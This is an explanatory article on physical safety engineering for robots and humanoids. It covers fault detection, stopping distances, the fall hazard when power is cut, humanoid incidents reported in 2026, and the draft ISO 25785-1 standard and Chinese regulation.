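A robot can detect some violations directly, for example by comparing motor torque with its limit. It can also catch a problem before it causes a violation by comparing its movement with the model's prediction. For example, the model predicts that 0.1 s of full braking will slow the robot by 0.20 m/s, but the robot with worn brakes slows by only 0.16 m/s. Its filter could then use a lower value for braking strength and leave more room.

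A stricter alarm rule gives fewer false alarms but delays real ones. If a healthy robot's prediction errors follow a normal distribution and it checks them 50 times a second, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off about every seven seconds. Requiring three such readings in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 12 days, assuming independent readings, but each real alarm would come 0.04 s later.

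Once the robot detects a problem, slowing down is often the least disruptive response. With a 0.2 s delay and braking at 2 m/s², a robot moving at 1.0 m/s needs $0.20+0.25=0.45$ m to stop. At 0.5 m/s, it needs only $0.10+0.06=0.16$ m.

If slowing isn't enough, a fallback policy can take over, perhaps to retreat from a person or return to a stable posture. The fallback has to work despite whatever has just gone wrong. A policy trained with two working knee motors may fail when one stops, and a policy that uses the same faulty camera as the original still can't find the person.

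The last response is an emergency stop, which a person or a monitoring system can trigger. For an arm bolted to a table, this usually means cutting the power while brakes lock the joints. The arm then stays where it is, though someone may still be trapped against it.

The monitoring system should be able to act even if the policy fails. A July 2026 Wall Street Journal article by John Keilman, carried by Mint, describes safeguards that range from stop buttons to microchips. Nvidia, for example, announced a system that interprets sensor data and stops a humanoid when conditions are unsafe. Fort Robotics combines data from the robot with data, such as a person's position and pose, from devices around the workspace. An outside camera can see past an obstacle that blocks the robot's view, but transmitting its data adds delay.

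### Why cutting the power can hurt someone

A safety stop that cuts power to a humanoid can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* uses the term "actively controlled stability" for a robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The category includes two- and four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels.

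Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 lb (91 kg). If an 80 kg robot is 1.8 m tall and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about $80\times9.8\times0.9\approx700$ J, compared with 900 J for the 200 kg warehouse robot moving at 3 m/s. If the robot fell like a rigid pole from a lean of 5 degrees, its head would hit the floor after about 1.3 s, moving at 7.3 m/s (26 km/h). A real robot's joints would bend as it fell, which would change these figures, but a person nearby would still have little time to move.

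The risk of a fall also changes the distance the robot must keep from people. Under the separation formula, an arm could stand still within 0.49 m of someone, but a stationary humanoid can fall on anyone within about its height, here 1.8 m.

A safer stop would have the robot step into a stable stance, crouch and sit down before cutting the power. Crouching until the centre of mass is 0.45 m high halves the energy of a fall. But lowering the robot this way takes time and needs working motors, sensors and software, one of which may be the reason for the stop. If the control software is sending dangerous commands, leaving it running can be worse than a fall. Engineers therefore need a separate controller for lowering the robot, and have to decide which faults still require cutting the power immediately.

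Makers have proposed several solutions. Neura Robotics says its 176 lb (80 kg) humanoid, 4NE1, tries to recover its balance if a knee joint stops responding, and folds up and collapses onto itself if it can't. Mint's report of this claim gives no test results. To avoid falls, Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases that hold the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. Agility, whose humanoids already work at an auto-parts factory, keeps them inside a Plexiglas cage.

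### Humanoid incidents in 2026

Makers of humanoids said in July 2026 that they knew of nobody their robots had seriously hurt or killed. This is useful evidence, but the companies have an interest in reporting no serious harm. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), but production figures don't show how many hours robots spent near people, so the rate of serious injuries and deaths is hard to calculate.

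In March, a dancing humanoid robot knocked over tableware at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) reports that three employees held it back while one tried to switch it off with an app. Nobody was hurt, according to Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*.

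People online described the robot as out of control. Haidilao denied this and told NBC News that the robot had performed programmed movements in less space than usual, after staff moved it closer to a table at a guest's request. If so, the staff broke a limit on where the robot could perform, and the robot couldn't effectively enforce that limit itself. According to HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*, an NBC analyst said the robot should have had an emergency stop but the employees didn't seem to know how to use it.

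Robots have hit children during performances. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes a Unitree G1 that kicked a kindergarten boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in Xinjiang after he leaned in close during its programmed spinning kick. He reportedly wasn't seriously hurt. According to the article, such a kick has a force of about 100 N, twice the limit for the weakest class in the industrial robot standard. Those limits assume adults. In March, a G1 had injured another child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi. A fence that kept the audience beyond the robot's reach would probably have prevented both injuries, regardless of what the robot could sense.

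Several other incidents followed the makers' statement. In August, a humanoid rolled on the floor at a robotics exhibition in Beijing while staff struggled to restart it, according to Говорит Москва's *В Пекине на выставке робот-гуманоид устроил истерику*. That account relies on a viral video and witnesses, and doesn't establish the cause.

In September, a video showed a humanoid in China kicking towards its developer and knocking something out of his hand. Accounts differ on basic facts:

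- Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* describes a public demonstration in which the robot kicked away the remote control. The engineer had to retrieve it to regain control.
- HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* (2026) describes a laboratory test of a Unitree robot in Shaoxing, recorded by security cameras, in which the robot hit a mobile phone.

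Neither account reports an injury, and Khaama Press says nobody had announced the cause. It could have been a wrong command, a software error or a hardware fault. If the object was the remote control, the robot briefly took away the operator's means of stopping it. That is a good reason to have a second stop control out of the robot's reach.

In another video, from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid robot, which then moved towards him with what looked like kicks. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) cautions that the recording doesn't show that the robot decided to attack. The movements could have come from its programming, from sensors that detected the push, or from a remote operator.

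In October, German police seized a humanoid robot that someone had allegedly used to grope a 16-year-old girl, CBS News reported in *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026). The case involves suspected human misuse, so it isn't evidence that a safety constraint failed.

None of these later reports describes a serious physical injury. They show that humanoids have struck people and objects in public and that staff have had trouble stopping them, but not that a policy violated a constraint it was trained under. The robots in the restaurant and the amusement park were performing programmed routines, and the reports don't identify any software limit that should have prevented the contact.

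Without published incident records, outsiders can't tell how often robots malfunction inside companies. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, alleges in a lawsuit that one of the company's humanoids cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash into a steel refrigerator door, and that the company dismissed him after he raised safety concerns. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* that Figure AI calls the allegations false and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

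### ISO 25785-1 and the rules until 2028

No international standard yet covers the main hazards of balancing robots at work. ISO is developing one, ISO 25785-1. The proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, explains why existing standards don't cover these hazards.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that need active control to balance |
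| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from a robot that moves around |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Balancing robots in workplaces closed or restricted to the public | Homes, shops and other non-industrial places |

Work on the new standard began after its approval in May 2025. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a US trade group, told a conference that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and hoped to publish it around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). By June 2026, it had reached the committee draft stage, in which committee members review the text. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, lists the remaining steps as a wider round of comments and voting across ISO, then final approval. The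 requirements can still change during these steps. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that the German standards body opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the text as a European standard as well.

Novanta says the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. That approach allows both a controlled collapse and a wheeled base, but each maker will need evidence that its solution works. The draft covers the robot itself, and a separate Part 2 will cover its installation in a workplace. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control.

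It would therefore not cover the restaurant in Cupertino or the amusement park in Xinjiang, even after publication. ISO refers makers of robots for non-industrial settings to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

Until 2028, companies have to rely on existing standards, general machinery and workplace safety law, and their own assessment of each application. Franklin notes that standards aren't laws, but companies have little choice about following them if customers or regulators demand certification. The new standard may come too late. In October 2026, Koetsier expected humanoids to start leaving their safety cages within 18 months, shortly before the standard appears.

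China is writing its own rules for humanoids. In August 2026, the government sought comment on a draft plan to create a coordinated system of standards by 2028, including test methods and safety. In December, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard to fill a gap in its compulsory rules for humanoids. According to Global Times, the proposal covers privacy, emotional dependence and accountability, and would require users to confirm intimate physical contact in advance. These provisions don't specify how a humanoid should stop without falling on someone.
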